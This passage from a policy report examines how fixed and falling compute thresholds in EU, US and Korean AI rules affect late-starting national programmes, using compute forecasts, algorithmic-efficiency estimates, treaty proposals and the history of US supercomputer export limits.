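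The estimates vary in quality. Where developers disclose a model's parameters and training data, or its chips and training time, Epoch calculates the compute directly. Otherwise, it may infer compute from the model's test results. For each test, it fits a curve to models whose compute is known and uses it to estimate how much compute the new model's score would normally require. It then takes the median of these estimates.

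When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model that used 7.9 × 10^24, and 2.0 × 10^25 for a Llama 3 model from Meta that used 6.3 × 10^24, the same amount the formula gives for Apertus. A regulator that had to rely on test results could easily mistake an efficient latecomer for a developer above the threshold, although the developer could correct the mistake by disclosing its compute.

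Aramco's Metabrain is the only model on the list from a state-backed developer in a country not usually counted among the leaders in AI. Epoch AI estimates from the model's parameters and data that training used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but rates the estimate as low-precision. Since this is only 10% above the 10^25 threshold, the true figure could be below it. Aramco's revenue far exceeds the $500 million threshold in the California and New York laws, but those laws would not apply because the model used about a ninth of the 10^26 FLOP they also require.

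Both Mistral estimates are also imprecise. Epoch derived the first from the cost of the training run and a French cloud company's prices, and the second partly from test results. Its estimate for Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10^25, is the same as its estimate for GPT-4. If the Mistral figure is roughly right, a late-starting European firm matched the compute of the best-known frontier model of 2023, and came under the EU's presumption of systemic risk, before any of the Swiss or Korean programmes reached that level. Mistral probably has more reason than those programmes to care where the EU sets its threshold.

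Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), had passed 10^26. Epoch labels the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative. The American and Korean threshold therefore covered very few developers in mid-2025, while the European one covered a dozen.

### How many models fixed thresholds will catch

Epoch's count will have grown since mid-2025. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed fixed thresholds by the end of each year to 2028. They built the forecast from the supply of computing power:

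1. They assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a 3.4-fold estimate from another forecast and the 6.3-fold growth in Epoch's historical data, with three times as much weight on the lower figure.
2. They assigned 40% of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models, research experiments and other uses.
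3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest run took about 90% of it.

They then filled each size range with randomly chosen models until the compute ran out, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first two columns of forecasts are running totals, while the last counts only each year's new models.

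| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

A fixed threshold catches more new models each year because it becomes a smaller fraction of the largest training run. In the median forecast, 22 models pass the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028. The same forecast has three models using more than 10^28 FLOP by 2028, a thousand times the EU threshold. A relative threshold, set at a tenth of the largest run so far, would catch 14 to 16 new models each year.

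Epoch's mid-2025 count of 33 fits this forecast quite well because it falls between the 23 models that Kumar and Manning estimated for the end of 2024 and the 45 they expected for the end of 2025. They also ran their forecasting model on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within its 90% interval. However, they had set its parameters using data from those same years, which weakens the test.

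The forecast is about models, and one developer can release several. Epoch's list had 2.75 models per developer. If that ratio held, 165 models would mean about 60 developers above the EU threshold by the end of 2028, five times as many as in mid-2025, and 81 models would mean about 30 above 10^26. These estimates are rough, and some of the developers would never offer their models in Europe or the United States. Still, the estimates make it seem unlikely that only a handful of companies will ever reach a fixed threshold.

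Using the forecast to prove that latecomers will cross the thresholds would be circular, though, because part of the growth it projects comes from an assumption about newcomers. Kumar and Manning had to assume what share of each year's training compute goes into the largest run. If the share is 50%, at most two developers can train at that scale, and if it is 5%, up to 20 can. They gave more weight to smaller shares because they expected newcomers such as Mistral and xAI to keep joining the leaders.

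Another limitation works in the opposite direction, because the historical data come from Epoch's list of notable models, which is less complete further below the frontier. National models are often well below it, so the forecast may miss some of the developers that matter most here.

### When a national programme would cross

A single programme's crossing date depends on its starting point and how fast its compute grows:

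years to threshold = log(threshold ÷ current compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

A programme at 6.3 × 10^24 would need about 16 times as much compute to reach the 10^26 threshold. It would get there in four years if its compute doubled every year, or in two if it quadrupled every year. The table adds the EU threshold, a programme the size of K-EXAONE, and a third growth rate of about 39% a year, which is how fast compute would grow on a constant budget with chip prices halving every 2.1 years.

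| Starting compute | Yearly growth | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10^24 (Apertus) | 1.39-fold, constant budget | 1.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 6.3 × 10^24 | twofold | 8 months | 4 years |
| 6.3 × 10^24 | fourfold | 4 months | 2 years |
| 1.5 × 10^24 (K-EXAONE) | 1.39-fold, constant budget | 5.7 years | 12.7 years |
| 1.5 × 10^24 | twofold | 2.7 years | 6 years |
| 1.5 × 10^24 | fourfold | 1.4 years | 3 years |

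The constant-budget rows show the drift caused by falling chip prices alone. A programme like Apertus would pass the EU threshold in less than a year and a half without increasing its budget, but it would not reach 10^26 until well into the 2030s. Even with falling chip prices, doubling compute every year would require the budget to grow by about 44% a year, and quadrupling it would require the budget to almost triple each year.

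National programmes have not grown that fast so far. In the ten months after Apertus was first released in September 2025, its cumulative compute rose by about an eighth. SK Telecom's second model used less compute than its first. Public programmes tend to grow in jumps, when a government buys a new machine or allocates more chips, so a smooth yearly rate is only a rough guide. Apertus 2.0 could be the Swiss programme's first such jump.

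A programme can also cross a threshold while falling further behind the leaders. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will be 256 times larger after four years. A national programme that started with the compute used for Apertus and doubled it every year would be 16 times larger, which would bring it to the 10^26 threshold written for the most advanced systems. Grok-3 used about 73 times as much compute as Apertus, and over those four years the gap would grow by a factor of 16, to more than a thousandfold.

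This kind of drift is mainly a problem for latecomers under European rules, because the American revenue tests and South Korea's state-of-the-art condition would exempt many of them from those countries' heavier duties. That could change if a US state removed its revenue test or Congress passed a stricter law.

### Whether they have enough chips

Growth rates matter little if a country lacks the hardware to sustain them. The table shows how long some real chip pools would take to reach each threshold if used for nothing else. The Alps estimate uses the speed achieved in training Apertus, and the Korean estimates use the speeds in SK Telecom's two reports. xAI's Colossus cluster is included for comparison, assuming 40% utilisation.

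| Chip pool | Number of chips | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alps, Switzerland | 11,000 GH200s | 50 days | 16 months |
| A.X K1 cluster, South Korea | 1,536 H200s | 6.5 months | 5.4 years |
| Next-round allocation, South Korea | 1,000 B200s | 7 months | 5.8 years |
| Colossus, United States | 150,000 H100s | 2 days | 20 days |

Alps could complete a 10^25 run in less than two months, even at Apertus's modest efficiency. A 10^26 run would take well over a year at that efficiency, or about nine months at 40% utilisation. Alps has only about a third of the chips needed to complete a 10^26 run in 90 days. Using a national research computer for that long would be hard to justify when other scientists need it.

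South Korea's teams are further away. Asia Business Daily reports that the government plans to raise its support for the three remaining teams from 768 B200s, a newer and faster Nvidia chip, to around 1,000. The article doesn't specify whether that is the number for each team, but it probably is, because SK Telecom alone based its plan for the previous round on 512 B200s running for about 70 days. Dividing the estimated compute for its A.X K2 model by that number of chips and that time gives about 540 trillion operations a second per chip. At that rate, if the three teams shared 1,000 chips equally, each would need about 21 months to reach 10^25 operations.

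These programmes would run out of chips long before reaching the 10^26 threshold, so its legal duties would not affect them. Switzerland already has enough chips to reach the EU's 10^25 threshold, and the law could apply to its next model. A single South Korean team could also reach 10^25, but it would need to use its whole allocation for seven months, whereas SK Telecom developed A.X K1 in four.

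A Korean team would need about 24,000 B200s to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days. The planned increase from 768 to 1,000 B200s would add about 1% of that number.

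## Whether better algorithms push regulators to lower thresholds

The argument about falling thresholds depends on how quickly training methods improve and whether regulators lower thresholds in response. No threshold in force has been lowered yet, and the EU governments that pressed for a change in 2025 wanted a higher one.

The formula behind the ratchet is:

compute needed after t years = starting compute ÷ g^t

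Here g is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. For the 10^26 threshold that the United States set in 2023, a g of 3 gives:

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026

That is below the 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP used to train the Swiss model Apertus. If regulators had lowered the threshold to keep it at the same capability level, Apertus would now be at nearly twice the threshold instead of a fifteenth of it.

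The answer depends heavily on g, because any error in g is cubed over three years of progress. By 2026 the falling threshold would cover Apertus if g were above about 2.5, and South Korea's K-EXAONE if g were above about 4. Published estimates of g range from below 2.5 to above 4.

### How fast training becomes more efficient

The usual figure of about 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that study compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, which makes g about 2.7 (95% interval roughly 1.8 to 6.3). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses a 2024 estimate of 2 to 6. But the data in *Algorithmic progress in language models* end in 2023 and cover only pretraining, the main training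 run, so they leave out the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that now follow.

More recent estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs, it uses three generations of Meta's Llama models. The models within each generation shared the same data and methods and differed mainly in compute, so comparing them shows how much capability extra compute adds. The paper attributes the rest of the progress at the frontier to better methods. Its central estimate of g is 6, but this is fragile. The second Llama generation alone gives 4 and the third gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

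*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) finds, using 809 models and a single exam-style test, that improvements shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a factor of about 3.5 a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also estimates a factor of 3.5 a year, based on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. That estimate includes gains from training after the main run, but it relies on only two model families to work out the effect of compute.

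A much higher estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least training compute that any model had needed to reach each level of a combined test index, and how quickly that amount fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. The author expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

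This method measures catch-up, meaning how soon someone can repeat an existing result with less compute, including by training on the leader's outputs. Catch-up is the relevant measure for the ratchet because a regulator wants to know how small a run can now produce an old capability. But the data are thin, and the yearly rate ranged from 2× to about 30,000× across the different levels. A critic who replied to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought this made the method unreliable, and added that developers may have tuned later models to do well on the tests. The critic still agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up.

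In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 and the 2025 estimates, gives a best guess that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Ho doubts that new algorithms explain most of this gain. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient, although the two models' designs are not that different. Ho thinks much of the gain comes from better training data.

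At the low end, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 2.1, based on experiments that tested past improvements.

| Estimate | Yearly gain (g) | Where a 10^26 threshold from 2023 would be in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7 | 5.1 × 10^24 |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
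| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's best guess) | 10 | 10^23 |
| MIRI (median) | 16 | 2.4 × 10^22 |

If algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, an American threshold lowered to match would now be where the EU's lighter duties begin. If the yearly gain were sixteenfold, a university server with eight H100s could reach the lowered threshold in three months. The evidence is too rough to choose between neighbouring estimates, but all except the lowest would leave Apertus covered.

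*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of using AI to reach a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, with better algorithms accounting for a factor of about 3. Epoch AI's more recent figure, a factor of 13 a year, also measures the cost of running finished models. These numbers cannot be used as g, because a developer can make a model cheaper to run by training it for longer. According to an estimate cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cutting the compute per answer tenfold in this way takes ten to a hundred times more training compute. A model can therefore become much cheaper to use while moving closer to a threshold.

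### Whether small developers get the same gains

The formula assumes that g is the same for every size of training run. *Algorithmic progress in language models* considered whether newer methods help large runs more, and dismissed the effect as negligible. Gundlach and colleagues concluded the opposite.

The researchers started with a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and swapped its modern components for older ones, measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the modern components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move from LSTMs (the design that transformers replaced), cut it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings. Adding published estimates for things the researchers could not test, such as better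 data, brought the total for small runs to about 76, compared with the 22,000 implied by the 2024 study for the period from 2012 to 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gap to scale. When they trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew from a factor of 7.9 at an easy target to 29 at a harder one. If that trend continues to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their reference point for 2023, switching to transformers would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 350. Other improvements bring the total reduction to a factor of 3,360. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, the total over about a decade might be only a factor of 20, less than the gain from better chips.

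Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped large developers more than small ones. National AI programmes operate at a much larger scale than the small developers in this comparison. A single H100 performs 10^16 FLOP in about 25 seconds, while Apertus took about 500 times more compute than the 2023 reference point. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, national programmes are big enough to get most of the benefit.

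However, if this result holds and savings shrink as training runs get smaller, the compute needed for an old capability will fall more slowly the further it has already fallen. Regulators who lowered thresholds to match would then make smaller cuts over time than if g were constant.

The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, and Anson Ho points out that the results for large runs extrapolate the measured trend by about five orders of magnitude. The trend could also change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large runs, but suggests that a long-term shortage of compute might lead researchers to develop algorithms that make better use of small runs. A low threshold might have the same effect, because developers who wanted to stay below it would have a reason to get more out of each operation. The regulator would then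 have to lower the threshold again.

Efficiency also varies between developers working at similar scales. In data from Mertens and colleagues, every major developer used compute more efficiently than small developers did, by an estimated factor of 2.3 for DeepSeek and about 60 for Microsoft. Within a single company, a model near the top of the company's efficiency range was 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom.

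A regulator that lowers its threshold as dangerous capabilities take less compute would probably base it on the most efficient models, which puts less experienced latecomers at a disadvantage. Suppose the best developers can reach a dangerous capability with 10^24 FLOP and the regulator sets the threshold there. A national laboratory that needs ten times as much compute for the same result would come under the rule with a much weaker model, and would be regulated for a capability it did not have.

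### Old capabilities and new ones

Better methods can be a reason to lower a threshold or to raise it, as Heim and Koessler noted. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why with a simple model. Money buys a number of operations, which depends on the hardware, and the operations produce a certain level of performance, which depends on the algorithms. An improvement in either has two effects:

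- **Access effect:** more developers can afford a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- **Performance effect:** every developer gets a better model for the same money, including the leaders, who have the most to spend.

Old capabilities therefore spread while the leaders keep reaching new ones first. A regulator who tracks an old capability will soon set a much lower threshold than one who tracks the leaders. Three years of efficiency gains at a g of 3 would lower the EU's 2023 threshold of 10^25 FLOP to 3.7 × 10^23. If the threshold had kept pace with the largest training runs, growing fourfold a year, it would now be 6.4 × 10^26, about 1,700 times higher.

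Pilz and colleagues mostly favour overseeing the largest investors in compute, which they argue deals with the most severe risks, "at least for a time". They also argue that society can use the delay before a capability spreads to prepare. For example, a leading model could find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. They are less confident about fields such as biotechnology, where attackers may have a lasting advantage. They think governments may have to stop capabilities from spreading in those fields, which is the strongest argument for lowering the threshold over time.

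The delay may not be long. The Washington think tank CNAS projected in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) that the cost of training a model with any given capability would fall about fourfold a year, or a thousandfold in five years. Even developers cut off from new chips would be only two to three years behind the frontier, as long as better algorithms remained widely available.

According to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whether small developers ever catch up with frontier developers depends on the measure used. The paper compares a frontier developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially with a developer whose spending stays fixed. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. On any measure with a ceiling, such as a test scored out of 100%, the difference eventually disappears. On a measure without a ceiling, it disappears only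 if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. On measures that grow faster, such as the length of task a model can complete, the frontier developer stays ahead.

The same distinction applies to danger. If an attack takes a fixed amount of skill, developers on a fixed budget will eventually be able to train a model with that skill, and a threshold set at the frontier will not cover them. If the danger comes from the ability to overwhelm everyone else's defences, the leaders remain the main concern. Fogelson and colleagues expect some capabilities to spread and others to stay concentrated, so a single compute threshold may suit some risks and not others.

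### How well compute tracks capability

Lowering thresholds as algorithms improve makes sense only if regulators can tell roughly how much compute a capability requires. Hooker doubts this in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She describes the relationship between compute and risk as "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and thinks policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

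Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer that draws on Hooker's essay, gives several examples of small models beating large ones, such as Llama-3 8B outperforming Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. It attributes these results to better data, better network designs and techniques applied after the main training run. Size is a poor guide to training compute, so these examples are weaker evidence than they seem. But the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found, which is based on compute itself, supports her point.

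Her criticism counts against lowering thresholds as well as against leaving them alone. If models trained with the same compute differ this much, a lower threshold would bring in a few strong models along with many weak ones. Cohere suggests changing thresholds over time and combining them with other ways of choosing which models to examine. Cohere develops models, so it has a commercial interest in these rules.

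Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the developer's software rewards its successes, has further weakened the link between training compute and capability. It can produce more capability for the same compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on this later stage of training with a smaller model. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more again. The EU, California and New York all count reinforcement learning compute towards their thresholds, so heavy use of it still brings a developer closer to the duties they trigger.

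Compute spent on answering users' questions is a bigger gap, because the thresholds do not count it. Models can often solve harder problems when they use more of this compute, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model trained below a threshold could therefore match models above it. A model of GPT-4's level, though, might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times more compute per answer. Counting this compute would also be awkward, because whether a model crossed the threshold would depend on how each customer used it. The paper mentions a possible fix, which is to keep the 10^26 FLOP threshold and add a lower one. For some latecomers, this could have much the same effect as lowering the existing threshold.

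Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues instead that if developers can reach the frontier without enormous training runs, there may be many more of them, and regulators will no longer be able to rely on tracking a few well-known companies. Caputo would prefer more transparency and closer monitoring of other inputs, such as data and the compute used to run models. These measures could affect small developers too, even if training thresholds stay the same.

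A latecomer whose model relies on long computation before answering also has to pay for that computation for every answer. This might be affordable for a few difficult research problems, but much less so for a public chatbot with millions of users.

### Proposals that start with a low threshold

The strictest proposals would set thresholds low from the beginning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft treaty, imagines a coalition led by the United States and China that limits the size of training runs. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the figures:

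| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Declaration and advance approval; the governing body can monitor or pause the run |

The treaty would let people keep using existing models, whatever their training compute, and it leaves room for exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Its revision clause allows the thresholds to be raised or lowered "as needed".

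MIRI cites falling compute requirements as one reason to start with a low threshold. It assumed the treaty would take one to two years to come into force. If g is 3, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what took 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP when MIRI made the proposal. The larger reason is that, according to MIRI, nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. MIRI calls its own choice of threshold a gamble.

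The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, and monitors would check that approved training runs used only methods from before the agreement. If this worked, g would stay close to 1 and the threshold would not need to keep falling. That would benefit latecomers, but they would lose the algorithmic progress that might have helped them catch up.

The treaty would also affect them immediately. All the Swiss and Korean models whose training compute is known took more than 10^24 FLOP, so developers could keep these models but could not train successors from scratch at the same scale. The update that produced Apertus 1.5 took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, more than eight times the limit for further training. Even the university server with eight H100s would pass 10^22 FLOP after about 37 days, so a longer run would need advance approval.

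The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, takes another approach. It published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for an international effort to control the pace of frontier development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, followed it with options for American law, which they also consider promising for an international agreement. The options include a temporary pause, followed by limits on what companies do with their compute:

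- at least 70% for serving outside customers, as an example;
- at least 25% for safety work, with nearly all the code and results made public;
- as an alternative to these quotas, a rule that companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.

The government would adjust the quotas as it measured the models' capabilities. The limit on models used for research could loosen over time. Neither adjustment requires a training threshold to fall as algorithms improve.

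Latecomers could still lose the chance to learn from stronger models. Lifland and colleagues count it as an advantage that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil, but any other developer that learns from the leaders' models would face the same loss, however little compute it used.

### Pressure to raise the EU threshold

In the EU, government pressure has gone the other way. In January 2025 the French government asked the European Commission to review the 10^25 threshold urgently and update it by 2 August, when the duties for model developers were due to begin. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that the request came from a document that also called for more support for European AI start-ups.

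By July, Germany had joined the push for a higher threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that both governments wanted to reduce the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI, was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states in September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law.

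The 2 August deadline passed without a new threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to changing the existing one, although experts and governments had urged it to. Tens of models were expected to exceed 10^25 within months. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, so legal difficulty does not explain the delay. Bertuzzi describes a tension between keeping the rules up to date and keeping them predictable for companies.

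France has an interest in the outcome because Mistral had probably already crossed the threshold. The falling-threshold argument tends to leave out cases like this, where a government uses its influence on behalf of a late-starting firm. But not every latecomer has a government with this influence. Switzerland, whose Apertus model is close to the threshold, is outside the EU and so has no vote in the Council.

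No law in force has had its compute threshold lowered, and a US control on the export of model weights had a limit designed to rise. The closest thing to a move toward lower thresholds is the draft federal bill that David Sacks attacked, which has a threshold of 10^25, but Congress has not passed it.

Three years is a short record, and most of these laws are much newer. Still, if g has been 3 or more, a regulator trying to keep the same capability covered since 2023 should already have cut its threshold by a factor of at least 27. The Commission has had the power to make such a cut but has not done so.

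Lowering thresholds is also less attractive to regulators because their workload already grows as more models cross the existing ones. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected more than 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

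## What happened to earlier export limits on supercomputers

AI training thresholds have only a three-year record, but the United States has restricted exports of computers above a set performance level since at least 1992. It raised that level more than a dozen times over the next three decades. Even so, buyers in countries that the US government distrusted faced refusals, delays and inspections over machines much slower than the best available.

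### The measure and the country tiers

These limits were access controls. An American company needed a licence to export a computer above a certain speed. Until 2006 the government measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. A buyer with a slower machine could still do a large calculation by waiting longer.

From January 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country:

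- **Tier 1**, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence.
- **Tier 2**, which included much of Latin America, Africa and South-East Asia, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS.
- **Tier 3**, 50 countries including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, needed one above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones.
- **Tier 4**, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy essentially nothing.

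According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, officials assigned countries to the tiers using six criteria, including a country's weapons programmes, its own export controls and its relations with the United States. The criteria did not include wealth or technical progress.

| Date announced | Tier 2 limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3 limit, civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
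| 1992 (before tiers) | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 (before tiers) | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 20,000 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | none | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | none | 190,000 |

Most of these figures appear in a report for Congress by McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. The tier 3 limit rose 27-fold in six years. Tier 2 countries gained even more, because the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) merged them into tier 1. A late-developing country that the US government did not suspect of spreading weapons therefore went from a fixed limit to none in five years.

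In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops (WT):

adjusted peak performance = weight × peak speed in trillions of 64-bit operations per second

The new formula multiplies each processor's speed by 0.9 if it is a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a long row of numbers, and by 0.3 if it is an ordinary one, then adds the results. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the earlier measure, MTOPS, had treated cheap off-the-shelf systems as equal to specialised vector machines, although the vector machines mattered more for national security. Under the new formula, an ordinary computer reached the first limit of 0.75 WT at 2.5 trillion operations per second, and a vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion.

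| Date | Limit (WT) | Equivalent speed of an ordinary computer (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| 2011 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 2012 | 3 | 10 |
| 2014 | 8 | 27 |
| 2016 | 12.5 | 42 |
| 2017 | 16 | 53 |
| between 2017 and 2023 | 29 | 97 |
| 2023 | 70 | 233 |

The sources for these steps are mainly official notices, such as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2014) and the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). The trade journal WorldECR (2017) reported the rise to 16 WT. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls.

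### Who wanted higher limits

The Clinton administration started the large increases. The United States and Japan, the two main manufacturers of supercomputers, had agreed on a limit, and in 1993 the administration raised it to 2,000 MTOPS. Japan protested and refused to go above 1,500.

Before the 1996 increase, the Commerce and Defense departments commissioned a study from Stanford University. The researchers judged that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that computers of 7,000 MTOPS would be too by 1997. The administration then chose 7,000 MTOPS as the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3. GAO found that the study contained no empirical evidence that these computers could not be controlled, and that the government had not analysed the threat from selling them to countries of concern. Computer export licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997.

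Later increases followed chip makers' production plans closely. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the industry expected eight-processor computers of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001, so President Clinton set the tier 3 limit at 28,000. After Intel introduced its Itanium chip, the Bush administration raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, the performance of a popular type of server with 32 Itanium chips.

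Computer companies had pressed for these changes. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the companies argued that foreign rivals would take any sales they lost, and that they needed export revenue to pay for research. The first argument was weak in 1998, when GAO found that tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from other suppliers without restrictions. Little revenue was at stake in China, which bought only about 3% of American exports of computers and components in 2004.

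The companies had better evidence for their claim that the limits no longer worked. Anyone could link ordinary computers into a cluster, and by 2000 people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. That was two and a half times the tier 3 limit announced that August. GAO's report includes a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, but that people in China and India knew how to build them.

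Ordinary chips soon exceeded the old limits on their own. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so if the 1996 limit had still applied, a shop in Delhi might have needed an American licence to import one.

The bureau used the same reasoning under the new measure. It justified the 2006 limit partly by pointing to Chinese clusters that already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. In its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012), the Bureau of Industry and Security cited new eight-core processors. Its *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) also cites demand from banks and hospitals, whose database servers were approaching 29 WT. The bureau expected the increase to leave the number of licence applications unchanged.

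### Attempts to hold the limits down

In late 1997 Congress required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to any tier 3 country. If any of four departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. This came close to lowering the limit for civilian buyers from 7,000 MTOPS to 2,000. Presidents could raise the notification level but had to justify each change to Congress. The level reached 28,000 MTOPS in February 2001. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law.

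Some evidence also suggested that slower computers could be dangerous. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The next month, the Department of Energy concluded that the test data might help them make better use of computers between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS in their weapons programmes. These speeds were below the civilian limit, which the administration raised to 12,300 MTOPS a year later.

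In August 2000 the president's report to Congress covered only 22 military uses for computers, although the study behind it had identified 172 that ran at up to 28,000 MTOPS. GAO called the justification inadequate and made a similar complaint about the 2002 increase. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the case for the new WT limit did not fully meet the law's requirements, but none of these criticisms brought the limit back down.

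### India's Crays and the PARAM

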